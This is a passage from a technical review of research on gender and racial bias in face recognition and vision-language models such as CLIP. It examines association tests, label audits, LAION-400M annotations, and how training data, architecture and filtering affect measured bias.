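Whether a study finds amplification depends partly on its measure. Zhao's formula applies only to labels that are skewed in the training data, so it would show no amplification in a balanced dataset. Wang's measure detects gender information in the output beyond what the labels reveal, and every model tested had some. By that measure, Zhao's correction did not reduce amplification, which was 12.9 points before the correction and 13.2 after.

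Wang and colleagues got better results with another remedy. They trained the object model alongside a second network that predicted gender from the object model's internal embedding, and penalised the object model whenever the prediction was correct. This cut amplification on COCO from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale.

### Changing the model

The retraining experiments already contain evidence that a model's design matters. With equal numbers of men and women from the same dataset, Albiero and colleagues measured these results on white people in MORPH:

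| Loss function | Genuine pairs rejected: men | Genuine pairs rejected: women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined margin | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.8 points | 3.4 |
| Softmax | 5.5% | 11.3% | 5.8 points | 2.1 |
| Triplet | 13.2% | 22.3% | 9.1 points | 1.7 |

Changing only the loss function cut the difference between women's and men's error rates by four-fifths but doubled the ratio, because the best matcher's error rate fell by a larger proportion for men than for women.

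In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) varied the architecture, which is the arrangement of a network's layers. They trained 29 architectures on gender-balanced parts of CelebA and VGGFace2, also varying the loss function and training settings, for a total of 355 training runs. For each picture, they counted how many pictures of other people were closer to it than a picture of the same person was. They measured the gender gap as the difference between men's and women's average counts, called ranks.

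Among reasonably accurate models, the overall error rate was only weakly correlated with the gap in rank (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so choosing the most accurate model is not a reliable way to get a fair one. However, a few pictures that the model places very far from their match can strongly affect an average rank.

The researchers then had a program search for designs with both low error and a small gap. It could choose among nine operations at each of three places in a network, which gives 9³ = 729 architectures. It could also adjust the loss function and training settings. On CelebA, the designs it found had error rates of 3% to 4%. No existing model with an error rate below 10% matched them on both accuracy and fairness.

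The experiment by Dooley and colleagues supports the claim that different architectures trained on the same data can produce very different error gaps, which is narrower than their conclusion that bias is inherent in architectures. The best existing architectures differed between the two datasets, so an architecture's fairness depends partly on the data. The gap also varied widely between repeated runs of some architectures, so a single run is a poor guide.

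In 2026 tests, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, and separately Kunwor and colleagues, also found gaps that changed direction between models. But those models also differed in training data, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of design.

### Which causes the experiments support

There is fairly good evidence that skin colour does not directly cause the error gaps in gender classification. Two teams using different methods changed skin colour and found little effect. Both teams had ties to companies that the audits had criticised, but they published their methods, and one tested classifiers that anyone can retrain. It is still unclear whether skin colour directly causes the gaps in face matching, because the synthetic faces differed in race as a whole, not only in skin colour, and the brightness study did not alter any images.

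Experiments give strong evidence that training data is one cause of the error gaps. Training on a single group changed accuracy on African faces by up to 27 points, and Groh and colleagues reversed the skin-tone gap in a skin-disease classifier by changing which skin types it trained on. Training on equal numbers of people from each group still often fails to close the gap, which suggests that the number of people is a poor measure of what a model can learn from their pictures.

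The sharpest disagreement is over whether data or model design matters more. Gwilliam and colleagues call data "clearly the determining factor", while Dooley and colleagues locate the bias in the architecture. Each team mainly varied the factor it found important. Gwilliam's team tested extreme changes in the data across four training methods that all used the same basic network, while Dooley's team compared many networks on fixed data. Training several architectures on several data mixes, with repeated runs of each combination, would show how much each factor contributes. Such an experiment would also need skin-tone labels, because these retraining experiments on face matchers balanced only gender or race.

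## Tests of stereotyped associations in image embeddings

Association tests look for stereotypes in the embeddings themselves. For example, a test might check whether photographs of women lie closer to pictures of family life than photographs of men do. Unlike experiments on error gaps, which count wrong answers, these tests need no classifier or correct labels.

The method comes from the Implicit Association Test in psychology, in which people sort faces or words into paired categories as fast as they can. Psychologists take faster sorting as a sign that the person associates the two categories. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues adapted the test to word embeddings, replacing reaction times with cosine similarities. Steed and Caliskan (2020) extended it to images in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*.

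### How an association test works

The researcher chooses two groups of photographs, *X* and *Y*, such as men and women, and two sets of pictures or texts, *A* and *B*, that stand for concepts such as career and family. For each photograph *w*, the test compares its average similarity to the two sets:

*s*(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

A positive value means that the photograph lies closer to career than to family. The effect size *d* then compares the two groups:

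*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the photographs)

Here is an example with invented similarities.

| Photograph | Mean similarity to career | Mean similarity to family | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Man 2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Man 3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Man 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Woman 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
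| Woman 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Woman 3 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Woman 4 | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 |

The men average 0.03 and the women 0.00. The standard deviation of the eight values is 0.0245, so *d* is 0.03/0.0245, or 1.22. By a convention from psychology, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

A permutation test checks how easily chance could produce this result. It splits the eight photographs into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways, regardless of gender. Only two splits give a larger difference than the actual grouping by gender, so the *p*-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

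The effect size *d* measures the difference between the groups relative to the spread of *s*. If every value of *s* were ten times smaller, the difference between men and women would shrink from 0.03 to 0.003, but *d* would still be 1.22.

### Models trained on ImageNet without labels

Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained on ImageNet's pictures without the labels. OpenAI's iGPT learns to predict the next pixel of a small picture, and Google's SimCLRv2 learns to give altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. Neither model could learn annotators' prejudices from labels, so any stereotype had to come from the pictures.

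The researchers repeated 15 tests that psychologists had run on people. They used the original photographs where there were any. Otherwise they mostly searched Google Images for the original words, such as "uncle" or "office", and chose pictures with plain backgrounds where they could. The table gives the effect sizes for gender, race and skin tone, with "n.s." for results that are not significant at the 5% level.

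| Association tested | Photographs per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 | −0.10 (n.s.) |
| White people with pleasant things, Black people with unpleasant ones | 6 | −0.62 (n.s.) | −0.57 (n.s.) |
| Light skin with pleasant things, dark skin with unpleasant ones | 7 | 1.26 | −0.19 (n.s.) |
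| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86 (n.s.) | 1.38 |
| European Americans with "American", Asian Americans with "foreign" | 6 | 0.25 (n.s.) | 0.47 (n.s.) |

Eight of the 15 tests found the expected association in at least one model. Ten of the 30 results were significant, too many to be explained by chance, which would produce one or two. But only the associations of men with career and of Arab-Muslims with unpleasant things were significant in both models. Most of the tests that found nothing used fewer than ten photographs per group, so they are weak evidence that an association is absent.

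A second round of tests on iGPT, using 20 photographs each of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, showed how much the results depend on the choice of photographs. The association of White people with pleasant things rose from −0.62, measured with six photographs per group, to 1.16, which was highly significant. The association of men with science fell from 0.44 to zero.

The career stereotype also depended on race. White men were closer to career than White women were (0.97), but not significantly closer than Black women were (0.20), and Black men were closer to career than White men were (0.89). Steed and Caliskan suggest that ImageNet may have few pictures of Black men outside stereotypically male settings.

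The result also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. These figures are for a middle layer of iGPT, the layer most useful for recognising objects. The features that iGPT uses to predict the next pixel showed very little significant bias.

### OpenAI's audit of CLIP

The OpenAI paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), acknowledged that the model had learned many social biases from unfiltered internet images and text. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI examined some of these biases in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) by counting the labels CLIP chose instead of calculating effect sizes.

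CLIP assigned each of 10,000 FairFace photographs one of 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a perceived race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

| Perceived race | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
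| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people almost twice as often as to any other group. Consistent with this, Hazirbas and colleagues later found that CLIP gives animal labels more often to people with darker skin. CLIP gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian people, contrary to the familiar stereotype, and more often to men (16.5%) than to women (9.8%).

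These rates depend heavily on the list of labels. Adding "child" to the list, without changing the model, reduced the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime-related or non-human label from 29.5% to 14.7%.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested CLIP on photographs of members of Congress, as Schwemmer's team had done with commercial services. When they used a list of 300 occupations and set a minimum probability of 4%, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering the minimum to 0.5% brought up "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. These associations would be hidden in a product that shows only the top label but might appear in one that uses the whole embedding.

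Later work has looked at other stereotypes. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes a 2023 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which CLIP-type models associated sexual descriptions more strongly with pictures of professional women than with pictures of professional men. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), whose title gives two of its findings, used neutral prompts such as "Photo of a dentist". It tested CLIP and OpenCLIP, a similar family of models trained on public web data, to see whether biases were specific to one of them.

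### The unmarked default

People often mention a characteristic only when they don't expect it, as in "female surgeon". Linguists call the default form "unmarked". In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan tested whether CLIP treats some groups as unmarked. After balancing the groups, they compared each of the 86,744 faces in FairFace's training set with the label "a photo of a person" and with labels that named a race, and recorded which label was closest.

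CLIP ranked a plain label, one that named no race or gender, above labels naming a race or ethnicity for 47.9% of White people, compared with 5% or less of Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people. It ranked the plain label above labels naming a gender for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Xiang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction on FHIBE.

Wolfe and Caliskan then averaged the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings within each group. A high average suggests that CLIP represents people largely by what the group has in common. The average was 0.573 for White people and 0.626 for Indian people, and 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women. The gender difference grew with age, reaching 0.071 for people over 70. However, FairFace's photographs of different groups come from different countries, so some of the similarity within a group may come from the settings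 of the photographs.

CLIP's treatment of White people as the unmarked default may partly explain the odd pattern of crime-related labels in OpenAI's audit. Each image receives the label that scores highest. If race labels fit White people poorly, a label such as "thief" is more likely to score highest for them than for someone whose image strongly matches "East Asian". This cannot be the whole explanation, because Indian people also received many crime-related labels even though CLIP nearly always marked them by race.

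### Guessing a gender that nobody can see

Developers train multimodal models to avoid stereotyped answers. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four such models in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. For each of 15 occupations, they used 60 generated pictures of people at work with their faces and other signs of gender hidden.

Three of the models almost never mentioned a gender when asked what the person was doing. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and usually chose male. The researchers then told the models to guess "male" or "female". The table compares their guesses with the gender makeup of the US workforce.

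| Occupation | Women's share of US workers | Pictures labelled male, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Chef | 26.4% | 100% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

No single guess is wrong, because the pictures do not show the person's gender. But a model that always chose the more likely gender would answer "female" for every hairdresser, so these guesses do not just reflect workforce statistics.

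The researchers also examined the models' internal vectors. At each layer, they projected the vector for each image patch into the text embedding space and found the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female terms. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the vectors leaned female in the middle layers, but this leaning collapsed before the output, while male leanings lasted to the end. A milder form of the pattern appeared in a version of one model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training probably did not create it.

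Marin-Llobet and colleagues call this the suppression of female representations. Since no woman is visible, the representation that fades is an association with the scene. The projection method may also be unreliable in early layers. Their interventions give better evidence that the association affects the answer. Adding a female direction to the middle layers changed a "male" answer to "female", while a random vector did not. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examines a similar question in CLIP's attention heads, the parts of a vision transformer that mix information between patches.

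Changing only the colour of clothing also shifted the associations. A pink hat roughly halved the male leaning for construction workers, and the female leaning for nurses was more than twice as strong in pink scrubs as in blue ones.

### Objects and backgrounds

That sensitivity to clothing is a problem for tests that use everyday photographs, in which men and women differ in their clothing, the objects they hold and their surroundings. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2025) measured its effect using four collections of gender-labelled photographs (COCO, FACET, MIAP and PHASE).

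Classifiers given only a list of the objects in a picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50% for chance. Those given only the background were correct 58% to 66% of the time, and those given a tiny version of the picture that kept little but its colours were correct 56% to 68% of the time. Accuracy from lighting alone was close to chance except in the PHASE collection, where it was 60%.

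The researchers then altered these features and recalculated each model's bias score. For CLIP, the score measures how far the 1,000 pictures closest to a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of a doctor", depart from equal numbers of men and women. For models that answer questions, it measures the difference between how often they answer "yes" for men and for women to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" The table shows how much the scores changed for one version of CLIP and for LLaVA-OneVision, as a percentage of the original score.

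| Collection | CLIP, 10% of objects hidden | CLIP, background slightly blurred | LLaVA-OneVision, 10% of objects hidden | LLaVA-OneVision, background slightly blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 11.6 | 14.3 | 31.1 | 165.8 |
| FACET | 21.9 | 9.9 | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| MIAP | 18.2 | 4.7 | 35.3 | 87.7 |
| PHASE | 14.7 | 43.1 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Changing the brightness, by contrast, never moved any CLIP-type model's score by more than 3% on datasets other than PHASE. Hiding objects could also change how models ranked against each other. On FACET, it moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased of the question-answering models to the second most biased.

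Hirota and colleagues conclude that current scores reflect these other features "rather than actual gender bias". Their results for CLIP do not support such a strong claim, because a shift of 12% to 22% leaves most of the score in place, although hiding a tenth of the objects may understate their influence. For the question-answering models, a large percentage shift can be a small absolute change. If a model said "yes" two percentage points more often about men, a shift of 166% would be 3.3 points.

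Some of the movement in scores also looks like noise. Hiding 10%, 20% and 30% of the objects on FACET moved Qwen2-VL's score by 41%, 2% and 69%, respectively. These results are therefore stronger evidence against ranking models by small differences in score than evidence that the bias is absent. The researchers sensibly recommend reporting how far each score moves under such changes.

### Results on controlled faces

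Standardised portraits remove most of these differences. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested CLIP and two similar models, SLIP and BLIP, on portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The database has 597 people, photographed from the front against a white background. All were recruited in the United States and stated their own race.

One test compared words for an in-group ("we", "our") with words for outsiders ("they", "other"). In the table, a positive effect size means that White faces were closer to the in-group words.

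| White faces compared with | CLIP | SLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Black faces | −0.01 (n.s.) | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Latino faces | 0.45 | −0.49 | 0.65 |

Only the difference between White and Asian faces appeared in all three models. The phrase "someone who is patriotic" was closer to White faces in all nine comparisons, and the difference was significant in eight. "An immigrant to America" was much closer to Asian and Latino faces in every model, but its association with Black faces was strong only in BLIP. "Someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" was further from White faces in CLIP and BLIP, but mostly closer to them in SLIP.

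The association between White faces and American identity therefore persists after controlling for pose and background, most clearly when White faces are compared with Asian faces. It depends on the wording, as Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge, and on the model. SLIP was trained on 15 million image-text pairs and CLIP on 400 million, and *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) links association scores like these to the training data.

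Controlled images also support the idea that White is the unmarked default in CLIP. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) used 21,000 images that gradually morphed one face into another. Faces closer to "White" in CLIP also tended to be closer to "person", with a correlation of up to 0.82. OpenAI's results on crime-related labels lack comparable support because they come from FairFace photographs, which vary in pose, lighting and setting.

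Using controlled images can reveal a bias as well as rule out a false one. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared CLIP's embeddings of faces with descriptions from social psychology. When the researchers varied one feature of a face at a time, CLIP's associations differed by race and gender, and smiling improved them more for Black women than for any other group. These demographic differences did not appear in two popular sets of uncontrolled photographs. A test on everyday photographs may therefore miss a bias because the pictures vary in too many other ways.

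Even on controlled faces, an effect size does not measure how differently a model will treat people. When Wolfe and Caliskan asked BLIP whether each person was an American, its answer was "yes" for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people. White people were 94 percentage points ahead of Asian people and 36 points ahead of Latino people, yet the in-group test had given the larger effect size for the Latino comparison. The two tests used differently trained versions of BLIP, which may explain some of the mismatch. Searches are likewise needed to test whether association scores predict image search results.

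## How web-scraped training data shapes embedding bias

CLIP-type models learn from hundreds of millions or even billions of picture-caption pairs that software gathers from web pages. Unlike in curated datasets, nobody picks the photographs or labels the people in them. The pairs are an obvious place to look for the source of a model's stereotypes, but until recently no dataset of this size recorded who appeared in it.

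Researchers have labelled the people in one web-scale dataset, compared large numbers of existing models, and trained new models on altered data. The choice of training data affects bias more consistently than model size does, but a change that reduces one kind of bias can leave another unchanged or make it worse. These studies group people by perceived gender and, in most cases, perceived race, but none measures skin tone.

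### Who appears in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, released in 2021 and used to train several open versions of CLIP. Leander Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in these pictures for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Because LAION distributes links rather than the pictures themselves, about 9% of the pictures had become unavailable when the team collected its copy in September 2022.

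The detector YOLO11 drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers dropped every box less than 30 pixels wide or tall, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures. When a person checked 200 pictures, 7.5% were missing at least one box and 10% had a box around something other than a person.

To label this many people, the researchers trained two classifiers, one for gender and one for race or ethnicity. Three multimodal models first labelled a sample of several million boxes, and the classifiers learned mainly from the boxes that all three labelled the same way. For race or ethnicity, the caption also had to contain a related word, such as the name of a country.

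The gender classifier scored 97.2% on its own test pictures, but this overstates its accuracy because the models had mostly agreed on those pictures too. It scored 90% on the FACET benchmark. Two people then labelled 648 pictures by hand. They never chose "male" where the classifier had chosen "female", or the reverse, but they sometimes marked a person's gender as unclear where the classifier had inferred it from clothing. On race, their agreement was 0.638 with the classifier and 0.654 with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the classifier's racial labels are about as subjective as human ones.

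About 42% of the people were labelled as men and 35% as women. About 28% were labelled as White, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no clear race label, so White people made up well over half of those with one.

Only 17% of the pictures show men and women together. A caption describes a whole picture, so if the picture shows only men, every word in its caption becomes linked to men.

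### Crime words in the captions

Girrbach and colleagues then retrieved every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole dataset. They left out pictures with mixed or unclear labels.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
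| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so a group that makes up 2% of the dataset would make up about 6% of the crime-related pictures after a 206% increase.

A caption can contain a crime word without accusing the person pictured. The list of crime words includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "battery", so some of these pictures may show police officers, lawyers, victims or people selling electrical batteries. The figure for Middle Eastern people may also be too high. The race classifier was trained on pictures whose captions named particular countries, so it may treat a setting or a style of dress as a sign of ethnicity and too readily label people in war reporting as Middle Eastern.

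The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions of any racial group, at 40%.

The researchers also had a multimodal model describe each person and looked for topics that came up unusually often with each group. The descriptions disproportionately linked Middle Eastern men with weapons and the military, Black men with basketball, and White women with pregnancy and flowers. Some of these stereotypes may come from the model that wrote the descriptions rather than from the data.

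The crime-related labels in OpenAI's audit of its original CLIP match these counts for gender but not for race, because the model applied them most often to White and Indian people. That model was trained on a different, private dataset, but the mismatch still shows why counts in a dataset need to be checked against the behavior of models trained on it.

### Predicting CLIP's associations from the dataset

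The same paper makes that check for gender, using words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, the researchers selected the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women. The dataset's gender skew for that word is the percentage of those pictures that show women. If 150 of 1,000 such pictures for "sailor" showed women, the skew would be 15%.

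They then measured how CLIP, trained on the same dataset, associated each word with gender. The score works like the effect size in an association test, but it compares pictures of women and men with a single word. A positive value means the word is closer to the pictures of women.

Each word now has two numbers, and the researchers fitted a straight line predicting the second from the first. R² measures how well the line fits:

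R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average for every word)

R² is 0 if the line predicts no better than the average and 1 if every word falls on the line. For 2,261 words, R² was 0.71 when the pictures of women and men came from LAION-400M itself. It was 0.57 and 0.64 with two outside collections, one of synthetic faces and one of everyday photographs. The model and the dataset counts were the same each time, so the 0.14 range comes entirely from the pictures used to probe the model. A second list of words, with more general adjectives, gave lower values.

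An R² of 0.71 means that the dataset's gender shares account for 71% of the variation between words in CLIP's scores, not that 71% of CLIP's gender bias comes from the data. If CLIP doubled the gender difference for every word, or moved every word the same distance towards men, R² would not change. A model that exaggerated all the stereotypes in its data could therefore have the same R² as one that reproduced them exactly. The remaining 29% does not necessarily come from the model either. Some of it may be labelling error, and some may come from indirect links, as when a word seldom appears with women but often appears with other words that do.

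The fit does not prove causation either. Gender patterns in LAION-400M resemble those in society and on the rest of the web, so a model trained on another web collection might fit the same counts nearly as well. Results for the image generator Stable Diffusion suggest the same. The two versions tested were trained on parts of a later collection, LAION-5B, yet the share of women in their images fitted the LAION-400M counts with an R² of 0.63 to 0.64. Running the test on a CLIP model trained on unrelated pictures would have shown how much of the fit is specific to the training data.

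The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the chosen words with people who were not White. The dataset has an excess of crime words around Black and Middle Eastern people, but this test did not show that the excess carries over into any model.

### Training on altered data

Retraining models on altered data gives much better evidence of cause. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from Google's WebLI collection. Some models used the original data, while others used a version in which an algorithm had equalised the numbers of men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation, discarding about 10% of the examples.

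Another version also removed correlations between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases, because a model might relearn the stereotypes from them.

The researchers measured two kinds of bias. One was a general lean towards men, which they calculated as the average difference between the probabilities CLIP gave to "man" and "woman" on 8,000 ImageNet pictures. The other was occupational stereotyping, the difference between how strongly CLIP linked an occupation with pictures of men and with pictures of women, averaged over all occupations.

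Balancing the data reduced both the general gender lean and occupational stereotyping, direct evidence that the makeup of the data causes part of the gender bias. Removing the correlations with objects reduced the general lean further but left more occupational stereotyping than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

The general lean depended on the data used last in training, even if that was only the final tenth. Occupational stereotyping depended instead on how long the model had trained on balanced data, whether early or late. A developer can therefore correct the general lean in a finished model with a short period of extra training on balanced data, but correcting the stereotypes takes longer.

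Balancing the training data did not remove the bias, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues judge it insufficient on its own. Wang and colleagues had reached a similar result with balanced versions of COCO and imSitu. In Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' experiments, balancing tended to improve image classification but make models worse at matching pictures with captions, although this harm disappeared with better-filtered data and a newer training method.

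### Comparing finished models

Few groups can afford to train 150 models, so most studies compare models that others have released. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Kshitish Ghate and colleagues ran the largest set of association tests, applying 26 tests to 131 CLIP-type models. The tests measured how close different groups were to pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures in each model's embedding space.

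A regression estimated the separate effects of the training dataset, the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training pairs. Only the dataset had a significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, a collection of 12 million pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with a general word for a person. Effect sizes were 0.33 higher than this baseline for models trained on LAION data and 0.61 higher for those trained on DFN, which a neural network had filtered for quality.

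Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for quality tends to increase bias. Their regression supports this less firmly than it seems to, because it pools tests on people with tests on flowers and insects and on musical instruments and weapons. A model that places flowers closer to pleasant words counts as more "biased". Those harmless associations grew most clearly with a model's accuracy on other tasks, while the correlations for race and age were mostly not significant. DFN's high figure may partly reflect a stronger association between flowers and pleasant words.

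DataComp, a filtered dataset, also had a slightly lower figure (0.36) than CommonPool, the pool it came from (0.40), though some versions of CommonPool had been filtered too. When the tests compared photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, photographs of Black people were on average closer to the pleasant words, the opposite of the usual stereotype.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, found that model size did matter when they counted labels instead. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION's collections of 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. They measured skew, the relative difference between the rates at which a model assigns a label to two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew is (12 − 8)/8, or 0.5. For race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups.

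The table gives the skew in crime-related labels on two image datasets, FairFace and PATA. PATA's images show people in scenes such as offices and laboratories.

| Model and training pairs | Encoder | Gender skew: FairFace / PATA | Racial skew: FairFace / PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 400 million | Small | 1.19 / 1.09 | 1.81 / 3.59 |
| CLIP, 400 million | Large | 0.23 / 0.20 | 5.28 / 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | Small | 0.45 / 1.86 | 1.64 / 0.69 |
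| OpenCLIP, 400 million | Large | 2.18 / 3.10 | 2.76 / 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | Small | 1.07 / 1.98 | 1.30 / 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | Large | 2.65 / 1.24 | 4.02 / 4.64 |

The larger encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP on both sets of pictures. In OpenCLIP trained on 400 million pairs, the larger encoder increased gender and racial skew on both sets. With 2 billion pairs, it again increased racial skew, but whether gender skew rose or fell depended on the set of pictures.

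The paper's abstract claims that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's improved gender fairness and increased racial skew. The table mostly shows the reverse for crime labels. With LAION data, gender skew was higher in three of the four matched comparisons, and racial skew was lower in three of the four.

Each row is a single model, so nobody knows how much the numbers would change if the developers retrained it. The large encoders also process larger images in smaller patches, so they differ from the smaller encoders in more than size. Skew is a ratio that becomes unstable when a label is rare. The large OpenCLIP models gave crime labels to only 3% of the FairFace portraits, compared with 13% for the large CLIP. The 3% is about 330 portraits, spread over 14 combinations of race and gender.

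Gender skew can also fall while harmful labels become more common. Al Sahili and colleagues tested a correction called Bias Prompts, which removes from each text embedding the directions that distinguish words for different groups, such as "male" and "female". In the small CLIP model, the correction cut gender skew on FairFace from 1.19 to 0.11, but the share of all portraits labelled as criminals rose from 8% to 28%. In the large CLIP model, it increased gender skew from 0.23 to 1.09.

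### Whether more data helps

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined the same two LAION collections by testing 14 models. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), the larger collection made models more likely to label Black and Latino people as criminals. Reading notes on the paper specify that this happened in the larger models, while the smaller ones did so less often as the data grew. In the table above, the racial skew of large encoders also rose with 2 billion pairs on both sets of pictures, but that of small encoders fell on one set and rose on the other.

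One possible reason is that the larger collection has worse captions. According to the Mozilla Foundation, an earlier audit by Birhane and others found that the rate of hateful text was nearly 12% higher in the 2-billion-pair collection. But that difference seems too small to explain much, and it cannot explain why small models would improve on the same data. A more likely explanation is that a large encoder can learn rarer associations when it has enough examples of them. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. It reports that dataset size predicted how closely the structure of CLIP's impressions of faces resembled that of human impressions.

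### Quality filters and worst-group accuracy

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers tests of 194 models and reports that curated data raised worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. This seems to contradict the finding that filtered data increases bias.

That figure comes from UrbanCars, a set of artificial images of cars against urban or rural backgrounds, next to objects such as traffic lights or cows. Its groups combine car, background and object, so the result has nothing to do with gender or race. In the other test, models identified whether celebrities in CelebA had blond hair. Its four groups combine hair colour with gender, and accuracy is usually worst for blond men, who are rare. The table gives average worst-group accuracy by training dataset.

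| Training data | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B (filtered) | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B (unfiltered) | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DFN-5B (filtered) | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| DFN-2B (filtered) | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| CommonPool-12.8B (unfiltered) | 82.1% | 60.8% |

The 25-point gain comes from the first two rows. On CelebA the same two datasets are level, and the other rows show no consistent advantage for filtered data. Even the gain on cars may not be due to filtering alone, as Sarridis and colleagues claim, because the two groups of models also differ in architecture and training method.

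Larger encoders did not improve accuracy on CelebA's lowest-accuracy group either. In 26 comparisons that changed only encoder size, the larger encoder was less accurate on that group in 16, and the average change across all 26 was a loss of 0.6 points. Models trained on more data tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.57 across all the models, but the datasets also differed in many ways besides size.

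Models trained on DFN data therefore show the strongest associations in Ghate's tests, and those trained on its larger version have the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Both results can be true because the tests measure different things. If a blond man's photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "blond hair" and 0.25 to "dark hair", the model labels his hair correctly, however close the photograph is to unpleasant words. An association test measures only the closeness to unpleasant words and ignores his hair. A filter that keeps pictures with closely matching captions could therefore improve a model's recognition of blond hair and also strengthen its stereotypes.

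Crime labels differ from the other measures because the result also depends on which other labels the model can choose for the same picture. More data can therefore increase racial skew in crime labels even when it has no significant effect on association scores and is associated with better recognition of blond men.

### Whom the filters remove

A common quality filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption matches its picture, then discards the pairs with low scores. If the model is worse at matching captions to pictures of a particular group, the filter will remove a larger share of that group's pictures. For example, if a group makes up 10% of the pool and the filter keeps 20% of its pictures but 30% of everyone else's, the group's share falls to 6.9%. A model trained on the remaining data will have fewer examples of that group, and it may be used as the next filter.

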